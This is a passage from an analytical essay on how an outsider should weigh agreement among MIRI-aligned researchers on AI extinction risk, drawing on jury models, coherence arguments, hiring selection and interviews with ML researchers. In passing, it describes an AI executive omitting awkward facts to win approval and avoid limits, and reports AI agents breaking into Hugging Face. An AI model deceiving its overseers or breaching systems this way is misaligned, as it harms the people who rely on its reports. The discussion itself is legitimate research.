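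Dellsén applied the ideal of independent judgment only to what experts say in their role as experts. In their private beliefs, they can still take account of what equally able people think, which it might seem irrational to ignore. A doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what she concludes from the symptoms and tests, even if on balance she would trust her colleague. Her report is an independent impression, meaning what she would believe from her own assessment before adjusting for what others think. When a MIRI researcher puts the risk at 90%, an outsider would learn more from the figure if she knew it was an independent impression than if it might already include his confidence in Yudkowsky.

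Dellsén also offered a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. He compared two groups whose members match one for one in how often they accept a claim, but in the less autonomous group, one member's acceptance is more closely tied to another's. He assumed that if the claim is true, both groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously. It follows that unanimity in the more autonomous group makes the claim more probable than unanimity in the other group does.

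Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, pointed out that the weak point is the assumption about true claims. The more dependent group is unanimous more often overall, so if it isn't unanimous more often about true claims, all its extra agreement must be about false ones. Wright showed that if we assume instead that both groups are equally likely to be unanimous about a false claim, the result reverses and the dependent group becomes the better guide.

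Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert accepts it 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. One acceptance makes the claim 70% probable, and two independent acceptances make it 84% probable. Two independent experts would both accept it 29% of the time. Suppose talking to each other raises that to 35% without changing either expert's individual accuracy. If all the extra agreement is about false claims, their joint acceptance makes the claim only 70% probable, and the second expert is exactly Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. If it is all about true claims, their joint acceptance makes the claim 87% probable, which is higher than the 84% for independent experts.

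According to Wright, Dellsén replied that he was only comparing groups that have already agreed, so it didn't matter that dependence might help people agree on the truth sooner. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the value of an agreement already reached still depends on how often the group would have reached it in error. Wright thinks autonomy is valuable for another reason: people who decide for themselves raise a wider range of criticisms, so mistakes in a hypothesis are more likely to be found. That gives an outsider a reason to prefer autonomous experts, but a weaker one if those experts would all have made the same criticisms.

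### How likely a researcher was to dissent

What a second MIRI-aligned researcher adds therefore depends mainly on how likely he was to dissent if the strong claim were false. Call this chance d. If he was certain to agree had the claim been true, his agreement multiplies the outsider's odds by 1/(1−d). If he might have dissented even then, it multiplies them by less. For an outsider who reached 25% after hearing from Yudkowsky, the most he could add is as follows:

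| His chance of dissenting if the claim is false | Largest multiplier | Her credence after he agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 27% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 32% |
| 50% | 2 | 40% |
| Two in three | 3 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 77% |

For a follower's agreement to be as strong evidence as that of an independent researcher with a likelihood ratio of 3, the follower would need at least a two-in-three chance of disagreeing with Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky were wrong. That is a high probability for someone who learned the subject from him, though not an impossible one.

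The outsider has to judge this chance without using the fact that the follower agreed, so she can't describe him as an ally of MIRI, which already implies agreement. She needs to picture him before he made up his mind: what he already knew about AI, how hard he looked for mistakes, and how he had treated Yudkowsky's other opinions. Barnett similarly suggests asking how likely a person won over by a friend's argument was to accept a good argument from that friend, and how likely he was to accept a bad one. If the friend is unusually charismatic, the two likelihoods may be nearly the same.

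An outsider needs to know how often people who have studied MIRI's arguments would dissent if the claim were true, and how often they would if it were false. Even a perfect survey of all these people would show only how often they actually dissent, so the outsider has to guess at least one of the two rates.

She also can't assume that a good critic would always reject a false claim. If the strong claim is false but the case for it looks sound on everything now known, even the most careful reader might accept it. Suppose she thinks that, if the claim is false, there is a 60% chance that MIRI's argument contains a flaw a capable reader could find, and that each reader who looks has an independent 50% chance of finding it. Suppose also that nobody would reject the argument if the claim were true. One such reader's agreement then multiplies her odds by 1.4, and three readers' agreement multiplies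 them by 2.1. Twenty readers would bring the multiplier to about 2.5, which is its limit, because even if the claim is false there is a 40% chance that they have no flaw to find. Yudkowsky's opinion had brought her to 25%, and the agreement of these twenty readers could raise that to about 45%.

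## Agreement among people who learned the same arguments

The twenty readers in the last example added so little because they were all checking the same argument. Juries face a similar limit. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) asked what happens to Condorcet's theorem when every juror hears the same trial evidence.

### Jurors at the same trial

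Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors think the person must have been there. Adding jurors would not make the verdict more reliable, because they would hear about the same hair. Under Condorcet's theorem, a growing jury approaches certainty only if each new juror brings new, independent evidence, and every trial has a limited amount of it.

Dietrich and List therefore placed the evidence between the facts and the votes:

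truth → shared evidence → votes

In this model, the votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. If an observer knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, she would infer that the evidence was badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If Condorcet's assumption held, she could infer nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

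The model also measures competence differently, as each juror's chance, p, of matching the ideal reading of the evidence, which is the verdict a perfect reasoner would reach from that evidence without knowing the truth. It assumes that p is greater than one half. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading, so the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Earlier models of dependence, such as those with opinion leaders, usually implied that a growing jury would approach certainty more slowly, but in this model it never reaches certainty, however large it gets.

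For an outsider, the useful result is what unanimity is worth. Let a be the probability that the evidence, read ideally, supports the claim if the claim is true, and b the probability that it supports the claim if the claim is false. Write R for p/(1−p). If n people all endorse the claim, the likelihood ratio is

(aRⁿ + 1 − a) / (bRⁿ + 1 − b)

which approaches a/b as n grows.

Now let the shared evidence be MIRI's published case for the strong claim. Suppose the outsider thinks an ideal reader would find such a case convincing with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false, and that each researcher has an 80% chance of reading it correctly. Starting from 10%, she should move as follows:

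| Researchers who all endorse the claim | Credence if they share one body of evidence | Credence if each has separate, equally good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 24% | 45% |
| 5 | 25% | 76% |
| 20 | 25% | over 99.9% |

If the twenty researchers split 12 to 8 instead of agreeing, she would still end up at about 25%, because a margin of four is enough to show which way the shared evidence points. Near-unanimity therefore adds almost nothing to a clear majority here, though it would add a lot if the researchers had judged independently. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials. If the evidence misleads often enough, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

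She would need a ratio of 81 to reach 90%. If a is 0.9, b could be no more than about 0.011, so she would have to believe that a false claim about superintelligence would almost never be supported by a case this good.

### The texts and premises they share

The model fits MIRI-aligned researchers to the extent that they learned from the same body of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), critics who founded the AI start-up Mechanize, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer and no single text that unifies it. But they say Yudkowsky is its central figure, and his book with Soares is the closest thing it has to a canonical case.

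Before that book, a newcomer would typically have met the case in Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong or in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ben Garfinkel describes Bostrom's book as presenting somewhat fleshed-out and tweaked versions of Yudkowsky's arguments in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post warning people not to defer too much to Yudkowsky. MIRI's technical papers then addressed particular steps in the case, and its workshops gave mathematicians and programmers problems that the institute had framed. Someone who read the essays, the book and the papers could think that three sources had confirmed the case, when all three mostly presented the same line of thought.

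People who hold the strong claim for MIRI's reasons take from these texts the steps about persistent goals and the pursuit of resources that *The Problem* summarises. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, also develops the point about resources. The same people take two premises from these texts about why the goals would probably be wrong: first, that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a capable AI could have almost any goal, and second, that human values are intricate enough that a slightly wrong goal can have catastrophic results.

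The older texts also assumed that AI would go very suddenly from modest to overwhelming ability. Garfinkel reports that many people in the field no longer find the arguments for this compelling. That helps an outsider a little. If some of them remained nearly certain of extinction after giving up a central premise, she would have to ask whether their conclusion had other support or had never depended much on the argument they used to give for it.

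The researchers don't all have the same evidence. Some have trained AI systems themselves, and all of them can now watch how such systems behave. But they tend to watch the same systems and interpret them with the same premises. Their separate experience can make their agreement stronger evidence only if it could have led them to a different conclusion.

### From coherence theorems to goal-directed AI

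For some years, people who held that a capable AI will pursue goals consistently defended this premise with a mathematical argument.

Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. She pays a trader a penny to swap her tea for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She now has tea again but is three pence poorer. Arguments like this, called coherence arguments, are meant to show that anyone whose preferences break certain rules will do worse, by their own standards, than they could have done.

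The best-known theorem in the area comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, one of which forbids going round in circles, then we can assign each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₖu(xₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the outcomes.

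Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligence would notice and correct any wasteful inconsistency that a human could spot, so to us it will look as if it maximises expected utility. A powerful system that maximises the wrong utility function would take resources from humans and stop anyone from interfering, so we should expect superintelligence to be dangerous unless somebody gives it the right utility function. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky opened a 2016 introduction to AI risk with a coherence argument, as a foundation for the rest.

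Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, objected in 2018. Take any system at all, and define a utility function over its entire history h and next action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the system does, it maximises this function perfectly. One of Shah's examples was a robot that only twitches. It satisfies the theorem and no trader can exploit it, but it has no plans for the world. The woman with the tea can also count as coherent if she values the swapping itself.

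Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument as having two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The worrying conclusion also requires that the system cares about how the world turns out. Shah thought there were decent reasons to expect this, for example that people will want to build AI that gets things done. But those reasons are facts about people and engineering, and don't follow from a theorem.

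Fernandez accepted that this was technically sound but replied that it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argued against Shah. Her title makes a weaker claim than the original argument needed, since a force can be weak or opposed by something else. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from AI Impacts, the research group she worked with, concedes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goal-directedness, and treats the pressure towards coherence as a separate matter.

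Yudkowsky's recent defence is more direct. He says developers train AI by grading the outcomes of its actions, which would remove any preference for running in circles. He gave the example of a recent incident in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. He thinks systems with arbitrary preferences about each small step would not have managed this. His argument is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, though its strength depends on how developers train their systems. As another commenter pointed out, it is also the kind of premise Shah said was missing.

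### Whether the readers missed the gap

The argument had been public for at least two years before Shah's essay, and many capable people had read it. If they had all missed the gap, their agreement would have been little better evidence than one person's opinion. Their later writing suggests that only some of them missed it.

One reader called the essay very surprising. A year later, Shah wrote that he would have found it extremely useful a little over two years earlier, and that he didn't think the community believed the point even then. But the construction wasn't new. An earlier paper contained it, a book on the philosophy of decision theory had made much the same point, and one LessWrong regular had already given it a mocking name. Another reviewer agreed with the mathematics but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever meant the claim Shah was attacking. On this reading, Yudkowsky meant only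 that a system that already has goals must pursue them coherently.

Garfinkel also changed his view. In 2022 he listed the coherence argument among cases where Yudkowsky had overrated an argument, and said he knew at least one prominent researcher whom the objection had convinced. After Shah and another reader commented, Garfinkel wrote that he would add caveats to the example or leave it out, because what Yudkowsky had said could be interpreted more charitably.

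Before 2018, a person who accepted the argument might have thought the theorem alone established its conclusion, or might have filled in the missing premise without mentioning it. An outsider counting endorsements would have counted both the same way. But the first person had misread the evidence, and the second was relying on an unstated belief about how people would build AI, which the outsider would want to examine.

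The people who pressed the objection also mostly worked outside MIRI. Besides Shah, Garfinkel names Eric Drexler, a researcher in Oxford, and Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. But Ngo was responding to Shah's essay and built on it, so we shouldn't count those two as independent, any more than we should count supporters who share a source.

This doesn't refute the strong claim, which doesn't depend on a single argument for one premise. But a fair number of careful people had not noticed that a step that sounded like mathematics needed an assumption about engineering. That suggests that b, the chance of a persuasive case for a false conclusion, is not tiny.

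### When careful readers find nothing wrong

The readers arguably deserve more credit. MIRI's arguments have been open to criticism for well over a decade on a website whose users enjoy finding mistakes, and most bad arguments don't last long under those conditions. If dozens of capable people have looked for a fatal flaw and come away persuaded, that is some evidence that no obvious flaw exists.

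In Dietrich and List's model too, extra readers help the outsider work out what the ideal reading is, so they matter most when an argument is hard to assess. With a still at 0.9 and b at 0.3, if each reader has only a 55% chance of reading the case correctly, one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of just 1.1, while twenty together have 2.9, close to the limit of 3. If the case is so clear that each reader is 95% likely to get it right, the first endorsement already has a ratio of 2.7 and the other nineteen add little.

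The case for superintelligence causing extinction is long and abstract, so it is probably one of the more confusing arguments, for which agreement among twenty readers is much stronger evidence than one reader's opinion. But this assumes that the readers make their mistakes independently, and people often learn how to interpret a text from the same place they got the text. A student who learned about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an introduction to AI risk would have learned at the same time what it was supposed to imply. Readers are also more tempted to trust a teacher's account when an argument is hard, so they are least likely to judge for themselves on the arguments where an outsider most needs them to.

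Someone weighing this agreement as evidence should give more weight to people who encountered the arguments after training in another field and who can say which objections they considered. It also matters how many people read the arguments and were not persuaded. Looking at MIRI's staff won't reveal that number, because most of those people don't go on to work there.

### Whether to count heads at all

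An outsider could try to avoid all this by reading the arguments and ignoring who believes them. Yudkowsky recommended something close to this in his 2007 LessWrong essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks, and at first we believe the geologist. But if both then give equally good, full technical arguments with references that check out, the geologist's advantage mostly disappears.

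Yudkowsky explains why with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it is on, the pavement is slippery with probability 90%, so knowing only that it is night gives a probability of 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on stays at 90% whether or not she also learns that it is night. In the same way, experts tend to believe true things because true things tend to have good arguments:

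truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

Once we know how good the argument is, the expert's belief tells us nothing more:

P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument)

This has the same structure as Dietrich and List's diagram. If it describes MIRI, an outsider who fully understands the case should ignore how many researchers, including Yudkowsky, accept it.

Few outsiders are in that position. Yudkowsky's essay assumes a reader with enough technical ability to follow the argument, and he calls an argument the reader can't follow "just impressive noises". He also says that in practice authority always carries some weight, because a good expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence and because judging a step may take intuitions that come from thirty years of experience. Both points apply strongly to superintelligence, where few of the steps are algebra. For example,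 an outsider who had read only the coherence argument would probably not have thought of the twitching robot in Shah's objection.

She might then treat her own judgement as one reading among many. Lewis (2017) argues for this in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He says that in nearly all cases a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among her epistemic peers and superiors, meaning people at least as well placed as she is to judge the question. Her own conviction should count for no more than any other peer's.

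Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After they share all their evidence about one tree, Adam thinks it is 80% likely to be an oak and Beatrice thinks 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything about their reliability that the bystander knows, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too. If Adam moves back towards 80% because the leaves look convincing to him, he counts the leaves twice, since he already used them to reach 80%.

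Lewis criticizes the usual excuses for overriding experts. He argues that someone who finds a decisive argument in an introductory course should assume the experts know it too. Someone who accuses experts of bias has to explain why she is less biased, and why no third group is better placed than both. Someone who thinks she has an insight the experts lack should publish it and see whether they change their minds. MIRI published its case long ago. By Lewis's test, the case gains credibility to the extent that it changed the minds of experts who studied it, and loses some to the extent that others studied it and remained unconvinced.

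His advice doesn't remove the problem of dependence. He explains why averaging works with a formula in which a hundred people's average has a tenth of one person's typical error, which holds only if their errors are independent. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he says we should correct for a bias that one group shows and others don't. Suppose twenty MIRI-aligned researchers put the risk at 95% and twenty other people who have studied it put it at 10%. A plain average is about 53%. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within the first group and 0.1 within the second, the groups are worth about 1.9 and 6.9 independent opinions, and the average weighted by those numbers is 28%. If the second group's errors are as correlated as the first's, the average goes back to 53%. So an outsider who wants to discount MIRI's view for shared reading also has to ask how much reading its critics share.

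Yudkowsky rejects modesty of this sort. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* answers the general position, though not in reply to Lewis, since it began to appear online in October 2017, a day before Lewis posted his essay to the Effective Altruism Forum. One of its examples is the Bank of Japan, whose policy some economics bloggers thought was badly wrong. A modest observer would look for reasons why the bank might know better, such as Japan's ageing population or its debt. Yudkowsky thought an amateur could sometimes be confident that the bank was mistaken. Share prices are hard to beat because people get rich by correcting them, but many other institutions offer no such reward for correcting their mistakes.

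A reader of the book's chapter *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* summarised its advice as working out case by case why experts might have missed something, and distrusting general maxims about how far to trust them. Yudkowsky grants that when two people understand each other fully and still disagree, at least one has made a mistake. Lewis thinks each should consider the mistake equally likely to be their own, unless they have an independent reason not to. Yudkowsky thinks the details of the case can often show who made it.

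He is right that expertise varies widely and that incentives are a good clue to where it fails. An outsider might fairly discount the views of people whose salaries depend on building AI, but she would then have to apply the same scrutiny to MIRI, whose staff also have careers and reputations invested in a conclusion. Lewis's demand that a critic explain why she is better placed than the experts still applies, and examining each case is one way to meet it.

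Whether she follows Yudkowsky or Lewis, she can't use the number of MIRI-aligned researchers as evidence in the way their supporters might like. If she follows Yudkowsky, she should judge the arguments and the incentives, and knowing that twenty people accept the arguments adds little. If she follows Lewis, the number of people who agree matters, but she also has to count the well-informed people who read the same case and put the risk at 10%.

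## Agreement produced by who joins and who stays

People who read MIRI's case and put the risk at 10% rarely go on to work at MIRI, so an outsider who visits the institute won't meet them. Because of this selection effect, a group can agree even if no member has influenced any other. Selection can weaken agreement as evidence more than shared reading does. When twenty people have read the same case, their agreement still counts as one informed opinion, but it may not be evidence at all if they got their jobs by holding that opinion.

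### From readers to staff

A hypothetical institute's founders publish a case for a surprising claim, and a thousand people read it. If the claim is true, the case persuades 100 of them. If it is false, the case persuades only 50, because more readers notice something wrong. Six in ten of those persuaded apply for a job, and the institute hires 20 of them.

| Stage | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
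|---|---|---|
| Read the case | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept it | 100 | 50 |
| Apply for a job | 60 | 30 |
| Get a job | 20 | 20 |
| Staff who endorse the claim | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The staff would be unanimous whether or not the claim is true, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1. An outsider who gives the claim a 10% probability should still give it 10% after hearing from all twenty, however sincere they are. If she had instead asked one of the thousand readers at random and he had accepted the claim, the ratio would have been 0.10/0.05 = 2, and her probability would have risen to 18%. If he had rejected it, her probability would have fallen to about 9.5%.

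She needs to know what share of readers accept the case. In the example, that would settle the matter, since 100 and 50 are the only possible answers, but nobody knows the real equivalents of those two numbers. If she thinks a well-written case could persuade anywhere from 2% to 20% of its readers whether or not its conclusion is true, learning that it persuaded 10% would tell her only a little.

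The size of MIRI's staff is also weak evidence, since any institute has some believers and needs only a few. If 100,000 people read an argument online and it persuades one in ten thousand, that could still supply ten researchers, about as many as MIRI has.

Selection begins before people form a view, because they choose what to keep reading. Yudkowsky's early essays, for years the usual introduction to the subject, run to more than 1,800 pages. In a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 28 randomly chosen authors from machine-learning conferences rated introductory readings on AI safety and preferred technical pieces aimed at machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. The readers who finish Yudkowsky's essays are therefore probably not typical of the people who build AI systems.

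Selection also continues after hiring. Suppose the institute hires without asking about the claim, and half its recruits accept it. Each year 5% of the believers leave, along with 30% of the doubters, who find the work pointless. New recruits, again half of them believers, replace them. A staff of twenty that began with ten believers would have about 16 after ten years and would eventually settle at about 17, even though nobody had changed their mind.

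### How MIRI has hired

MIRI used to recruit researchers gradually. Candidates typically started working on the kinds of problems MIRI posed, found that they liked them, and attended a workshop where MIRI's staff could get to know them. Some then did contract work before taking a full-time job. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, ran programmes meant to steer promising people towards MIRI, and its staff also looked for candidates at their ordinary workshops. Around 2018, some of those staff started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops intended partly to find people who might work on MIRI's projects.

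In *AIRCS workshop*, Arthur, a rejected candidate, described the selection process from a candidate's perspective. Job candidates attended the workshop alongside the other participants and a recruiter, and conversations continued around the fire on the last night. After days of talking with a candidate, a recruiter knows a good deal about what he believes as well as how he thinks. Even a recruiter who meant to judge only how the candidate thinks would find it hard to keep his beliefs from affecting the decision.

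While working at MIRI, Buck Shlegeris said it had made around five engineering hires in a period when he had expected about twice as many. He also worried that many people who would suit MIRI didn't realise it and might be put off applying. With so few hires, a handful of decisions by recruiters and applicants could determine how much the staff agreed.

The fullest account of what MIRI selected for comes from one of its researchers, in a 2021 LessWrong discussion. He said its hiring, especially of researchers between 2015 and 2017, reliably brought in people with a certain philosophical stance and mathematical taste. He described the stance as taking seriously the idea that you are an algorithm, rather than a collection of atoms or a soul. The taste was for things like Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, and the programming language Haskell.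 He thought agreement about the probability of doom or how soon AI would arrive had hardly mattered by comparison.

He argued that the stance doesn't dictate the conclusion, citing four people who share it strongly, Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about the risk. Their views on timelines, strategy and the chance of disaster range widely. He also thought that most of the selection happened before people came to MIRI, because the stance drew them to LessWrong. Many of them, himself included, had already been thinking that way and were glad to find others who did.

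If that is right, some MIRI researchers reached part of the worldview without relying on Yudkowsky, which is one of the two ways Goldman thought a second opinion could add evidence. But the outsider can't infer much from this, because a popular website will attract people who had already arrived at almost any set of ideas. She would need to know how many others thought about the same questions and reached different conclusions.

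Another participant doubted that the stance was a real thing. The favoured topics seemed to him to have little in common except that people around MIRI liked them. Someone might acquire the taste by reading MIRI's work and absorbing its opinions about what is interesting. In that case, hiring for the taste would select people who readily absorb MIRI's opinions. The researcher predicted that MIRI's employees would have been unusually interested in these ideas if shown them before they discovered LessWrong, but he admitted that this was hard to verify. He had also looked for a question about the stance in old surveys of LessWrong users, and he counted its absence as some evidence against his own theory.

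### Selection on method and selection on conclusion

The thousand readers might include 200 with the right philosophical and mathematical taste, among them everyone who accepts the claim. If the institute instead picks twenty of these 200 without asking what they concluded, it should expect about ten believers if the claim is true and five if it is false. If the twenty judged independently and exactly ten accepted the claim, the likelihood ratio would be about 18 in the claim's favor. An even split among people hired for their taste can therefore be much stronger evidence for the claim than unanimous agreement among people hired because they accept it.

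MIRI-aligned researchers were chosen for thinking alike, so their judgments are unlikely to be independent. If people who think this way all tend to reach the same verdict, agreement among twenty of them is worth about as much as one person's judgment. An outsider is then mostly relying on how well their shared method suits the question.

The MIRI researcher explained well how a shared method also preserves shared mistakes. Philosophical ability is hard to test objectively, so people judge it partly by whether a candidate agrees with them. An interviewer can turn away candidates who make a mistake he understands, but if he is unknowingly making a mistake himself, he can't prefer candidates who avoid it, and they may seem confused to him. The researcher didn't think MIRI was worse in this respect than academic philosophy, which is plausible, but a group hired this way will still have more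 correlated errors than its members' intelligence would suggest.

The evidence favours the view that MIRI selected the researchers who joined by about 2017 for their method. This account comes from only one insider, but the dates support it, since MIRI could hardly have hired people in 2016 for a pessimism that its leaders reached only around 2020. MIRI may well have selected for the weak claim, because someone who thought AI posed no serious danger had little reason to take the job. The insider couldn't rule out a large selection effect of that kind among applicants, and he granted that people are more likely to work for an organisation whose story they accept.

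Anyone who now applies to MIRI's communications or governance teams knows that it campaigns publicly on the strong claim. No detailed account of these recent hires seems to exist, but the jobs almost inevitably select for people who already accept the claim, so an outsider should give their agreement very little weight as evidence. The agreement of researchers who joined earlier could still count for something, if she can find out how they became nearly certain after joining.

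MIRI's current staff may agree partly because earlier doubters left. Shlegeris, Taylor and Critch all once worked there, and none of them is known for the leaders' near-certainty. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and three cases can't show that doubters leave MIRI faster than believers. Testing that would require figures for everyone who has left.

### Who writes the arguments

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster sceptical of high estimates of AI risk, complained in 2023 that the arguments that reach readers are also selected. He pointed out to Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey, that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to show that Bensinger's views were wrong.

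This could matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose there are ten points for a claim and ten against it, all equally strong. The claim's supporters work on it full time and publish nine of their points. Its critics write occasionally, in their spare time, and publish four. A reader who takes the published points at face value will lean towards the claim, though the full set is evenly balanced.

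Bensinger replied that MIRI also publishes arguments on the other side, and cited his own post against being maximally pessimistic. Another commenter objected that one post is little compared with everything MIRI has written about the danger. Bensinger answered that the volume of arguments for a view can't by itself show that someone has filtered them, since people also write a lot in defence of correct views. Showing that requires some account of why these particular people argue as they do.

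Bensinger argued that MIRI's incentives had favored optimism. Its founders wanted to speed AI up, and their friends were mostly enthusiasts for technology. Its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, liked MIRI's optimism and withdrew his support within a few years as it grew gloomier. Bensinger didn't believe that pessimism had made MIRI richer or its staff happier. He thought that the much larger field of machine learning had financial and social reasons to argue that its products were safe. He considered the selection of arguments a real but minor problem, which usually means that a reader has to search for some extra minutes.

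The history of Thiel's donations is decent evidence that MIRI didn't adopt its view for money. But Sempere's complaint doesn't depend on motives. People who sincerely think the risk is very high will naturally spend their working days on the reasons for it. The extra minutes of searching help only if somebody has written the missing points down, and Bensinger himself said that machine-learning researchers had an incentive to avoid the subject. If most researchers in a field keep quiet, the other side's arguments don't get written, however large the field is. Some rebuttals now come from people with a commercial stake in AI, such as the founders of Mechanize, and readers have to allow for their interests as well.

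In the jury model, this kind of filter raises b, the chance that a false claim has a persuasive case behind it. The filter affects everyone who reads the published arguments, including people who have never met anyone from MIRI. So even if the outsider learned what share of all readers accept the case, she would still have to consider how much of that share was due to one side's extra effort.

### Machine-learning researchers who heard the case

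The closest thing to the missing figure comes from AI Risk Discussions, a set of interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates recruited 92 of them from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and found the other five by recommendation. The invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already cared about them. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates described the method in a talk, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*.

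Gates asked the researchers what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and that this is also dangerous. To illustrate the second, Gates described an AI acting as chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and leaves awkward facts out of its memo to get it.

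Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 (58%) said at some point that it was valid. For the second argument, it was 55 of 91 (60%). The share who accepted both was lower, at 44% of the 68 academics who responded to both arguments and slightly less among people in industry.

These shares depend on a generous rule, which counted people as accepting an argument if they ever called it valid, even if they also called it invalid. Of the 91 people who discussed the second argument, 51 called it invalid at some point. If those 51 count as unpersuaded, at most 40 people, or 44%, accepted it. Some who rejected the arguments expected developers to solve the problem in their normal work, or to catch faults by testing before release. Others said that designers wouldn't give an AI such an objective, or that humans have alignment problems too.

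Most of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the first argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment, and those 30 were about half of all the interviewees new to the term. The answers from people new to the term are the closest this data comes to the independent evidence an outsider wants, because these people had probably not sought out the arguments and no institute had picked them for their answers.

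In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports a weak but fairly consistent pattern in which those who already knew the field were somewhat more sympathetic. A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), similarly found the least concern among those least familiar with AI safety. People may become worried as they learn more, or people inclined to worry may be more likely to learn more. We can't tell which from a correlation measured at one time, and in the second case familiarity is another stage of selection.

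Gates also found that researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, a measure of how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite that work. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so a few could have appeared by chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that these arguments persuade only people who know little about machine learning.

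The sample has a serious weakness. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, so roughly 1,700 people or more ignored the invitation. Those who accepted tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time, wanted to help, or wanted the money. They didn't know the real topic, so their views on AI risk probably didn't affect whether they replied. But friendly people may be more willing to tell an interviewer that the interviewer's argument has some merit, especially when the interviewer has just spent half an hour explaining it. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT appeared, and Russia invaded Ukraine during them, which Gates thought might have made the world feel less stable to some interviewees.

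Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People who had rejected the first argument were more likely to report an effect than people who had accepted it, so this figure isn't a conversion rate.

The interviews also give some evidence about how many people go from accepting an argument to working on it. Of the 55 people whose answers about doing alignment research were recorded, three already did it and 13 were potentially interested. None of those 13 later reported doing anything new at work as a result. Among people who answered both questions, interest was about as common in those who rejected the first argument as in those who accepted it, though Gates tended not to ask the most sceptical people about their interest. Many said that they had other skills and priorities, or needed a concrete problem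 close to their own research. Most people who find the arguments valid evidently do not change careers over them, so those who do must differ in some other way, such as having stronger conviction or a taste for this kind of problem.

If twenty people were picked at random from the 95 who responded to the first argument, about twelve would be expected to have accepted it, and the chance that all twenty had would be about one in 340,000. Full agreement in a group of that size, even on this one premise, would therefore need some explanation beyond the argument's appeal to AI researchers in general. The strong claim goes much further than either argument. Someone could accept both and still put the chance of extinction at 1%, and the main interview questions didn't cover that probability. Since MIRI's case needs both premises, it is very unlikely that more than 44% of such researchers would accept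 the strong claim for MIRI's reasons on hearing it. The share is probably far lower, since the median answer in AI Impacts' survey of the field was around 5%.

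## Agreement produced by deference and conversation

Twenty AI researchers picked at random would disagree about the strong claim at first, but they might come to agree if they worked together. Colleagues learn one another's conclusions, and their opinions tend to converge. Sometimes they converge because each has learned something new, and sometimes because they have all become more confident in what one of them already thought. An outsider who hears from them afterwards sees the same agreement in both cases.

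### An information cascade, person by person

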